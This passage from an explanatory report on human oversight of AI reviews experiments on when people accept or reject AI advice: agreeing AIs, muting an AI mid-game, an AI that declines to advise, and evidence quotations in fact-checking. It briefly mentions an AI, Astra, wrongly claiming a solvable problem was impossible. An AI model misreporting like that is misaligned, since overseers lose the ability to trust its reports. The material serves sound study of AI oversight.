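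The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%, and always choosing the better of the two would have given 77.6%. When a team was wrong and an AI was right, the team adopted the right answer 94.4% of the time. But in about half of all cases, the teams had no first answer or weren't confident in it, so they often had little to give up. This makes it misleading to compare their rate with the much lower RAIR of physicians using CORA.

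Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A second AI that shares people's mistake can therefore make them much less willing to accept a correction.

Two AIs can also agree on a wrong answer. When they did, the teams gave up more than 10% of their right answers for wrong ones, compared with 1.7% overall. Showing people that two AIs agree therefore seems to raise RAIR when the AIs are right and lower RSR when they are wrong. Agreement may not have caused all of these differences, because Gor and colleagues did not randomly vary whether the AIs agreed, and AIs may agree more often on easier questions.

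How much agreement between AIs should count depends on whether they reached their answers independently. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. They chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing that the assessments agreed made people follow the advice more often, while seeing that they disagreed made no difference. People may therefore be reassured when two copies of the same model make the same error.

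The trivia tournament also included something close to Article 14's "stop" button. In another part of the game, the AIs could answer on a team's behalf and lose it points, but the team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed points that its AIs would have earned. Of the decisions to mute, 73% came later than would have been best and 18% came too early. The early ones were further from the best moment, missing it by almost ten questions out of 20 on average. This supports giving people the power to stop an AI and warning them that they can stop it too soon.

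None of this required players to have a particular view of an AI's mind. They knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and judged them by their results. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right AI answer more often as the rounds went on, rising from 27.1% of cases to 75.0%. Choosing well between two AIs should help people accept more right answers without giving up more of their own right answers, though the players may also have improved for other reasons.

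### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Another approach is to give people less advice so that they keep listening, as Penda did when it limited its red alerts. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose, in a judge-advisor task. For roughly half of them, the AI advised on every decision. The others read that it would advise only when its input seemed useful, and it declined to advise on two of the middle four decisions.

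The researchers then compared how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, where both versions of the AI always gave advice. They counted as experts the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Share who accepted the advice | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

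The experts accepted more advice from an AI that had sometimes declined to give it. Other people accepted slightly less, though this difference could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to this AI, so their response seems to have depended on how skilled they thought they were.

Some of the accepted advice made no difference to accuracy, because each question had two equally good answers and the AI could recommend one to a person who had chosen the other. The clearest evidence that under-reliance fell comes from decisions where the experts' first answer was wrong. Before the two versions of the AI began to differ, experts accepted advice from both at similar rates (56.7% and 60.6%). Afterwards, they accepted 41.4% of the advice from the AI that always advised and 67.2% from the one that sometimes declined. Declining to advise therefore seems to have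 kept experts from losing interest more than it made them more willing to listen. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Experts who used the AI that sometimes declined also reported less mental effort (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). This may partly explain why they accepted more advice, but the researchers estimate that it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase. The AI that always advised also recommended a different option on two of the middle decisions, even to people whose choice was already good. Experts may have stopped heeding its advice partly because of these unnecessary objections, although the researchers found no sign that those who faced more disagreements accepted less advice later.

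Participants only had to believe that the AI advised selectively, not anything about its mind. The experts' confidence in its advice didn't rise significantly. Their RAIR rose, but the effect on RSR couldn't be measured because the AI's advice was always right. An AI that keeps experts receptive could also make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In the study the AI declined at random, whereas a real system could decline when it was unsure, which would keep some of those mistakes from reaching anyone. The drawback is that a system can't warn anyone about a case when it declines to advise on it.

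### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has produced the best evidence of a remedy that helps people when an AI is right without harming them when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, this AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters.

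On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdict when it was confident and the human one when it was not, which raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with the difficult sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of its output and a tenth worked without help. People who saw only search results and selected quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the scores were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

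When the AI was right, adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw the same material did significantly worse than those without help. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this harm but also removed the benefit. People who saw only the search results, without the selected quotations, did about as well as those without help.

Quotations may help because they let people check a claim without knowing which answer the AI preferred. They can still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. They also work whether people think of the AI as a search engine, a text predictor or a reasoner, because they come from other people's websites. With quotations for the difficult sentences, combined accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%.

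These results suggest that quotations raise RAIR without lowering RSR, but the experiment didn't measure either ratio. Participants gave no first answer, and those with quotations didn't see the AI's verdict, so they had no objection to heed or ignore. Hiding the verdict could work for fact-checking but not for an urgent alert, where a clinician needs to know that something is wrong before deciding what evidence to read.

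The benefit also didn't last. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Showing quotations then made no detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made raters less accurate. An employer who adopts a remedy would therefore need to keep testing it as the staff and the AI change.

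Leaving confident cases to the AI also means nobody reviews most of its verdicts. In this experiment, people handled 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. Except for some biometric matches, which two people must confirm, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, but somebody must be able to monitor the system and stop it. Overseers could check a random sample of the AI's confident answers to see whether they are still reliable.

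### Teaching people that models only predict text

None of these remedies involves telling overseers what a model is, but their training might. The Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union has softened this duty, and companies must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The change does not specify what the training should say about how a language model works.

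A company could tell its overseers that a language model is "just" a text predictor. This message is easy to remember and might discourage people from treating fluent writing as proof of knowledge. The video experiment gives some support for explaining how models work, because people who watched the machine video became more likely to reject self-contradictory answers. But the video did not include the claim that models don't think, so the result is not evidence for teaching the slogan.

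The word "just" suggests that a model has no grounds for an objection, and people who believe this may reject its right answers too. In Yazan and colleagues' first experiment, people who doubted a chatbot's ability tended to reject its right answers more often. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive when it argued against mistaken claims. Neither experiment taught people that models are text predictors, but both suggest that lowering people's opinion of a model can lead them to rely on it too little.

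We can estimate what such a lesson would have to achieve from the CORA experiment, in which CORA alone was right in 171 cases and the physician alone in 48. Suppose the lesson made physicians more sceptical in general, lowering RAIR by 0.1 and raising RSR by 0.1. They would lose about 17 right answers and gain about 5. To break even, the lesson would have to raise RSR by about 3.6 times as much as it lowered RAIR. The same lesson would be worthwhile if the AI were usually wrong when it disagreed with them.

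The slogan also doesn't help people judge when a model is right, as Astra's physics results show. An examiner taught that Astra was "just" predicting text might have been less likely to check the experts' solutions for errors. Teaching overseers that models reason like people would also be harmful if it led them to accept Astra's claim that a solvable problem was impossible.

It would be safer to explain how a model produces text and then show overseers its record on cases like theirs, including the kinds of mistakes it makes. This would fit Article 14's requirement that overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations. Employers could also show each overseer their own record, as Penda did with unresolved alerts. For past disagreements, that record could include how many wrong answers the overseer accepted from the machine and how many right ones they rejected.
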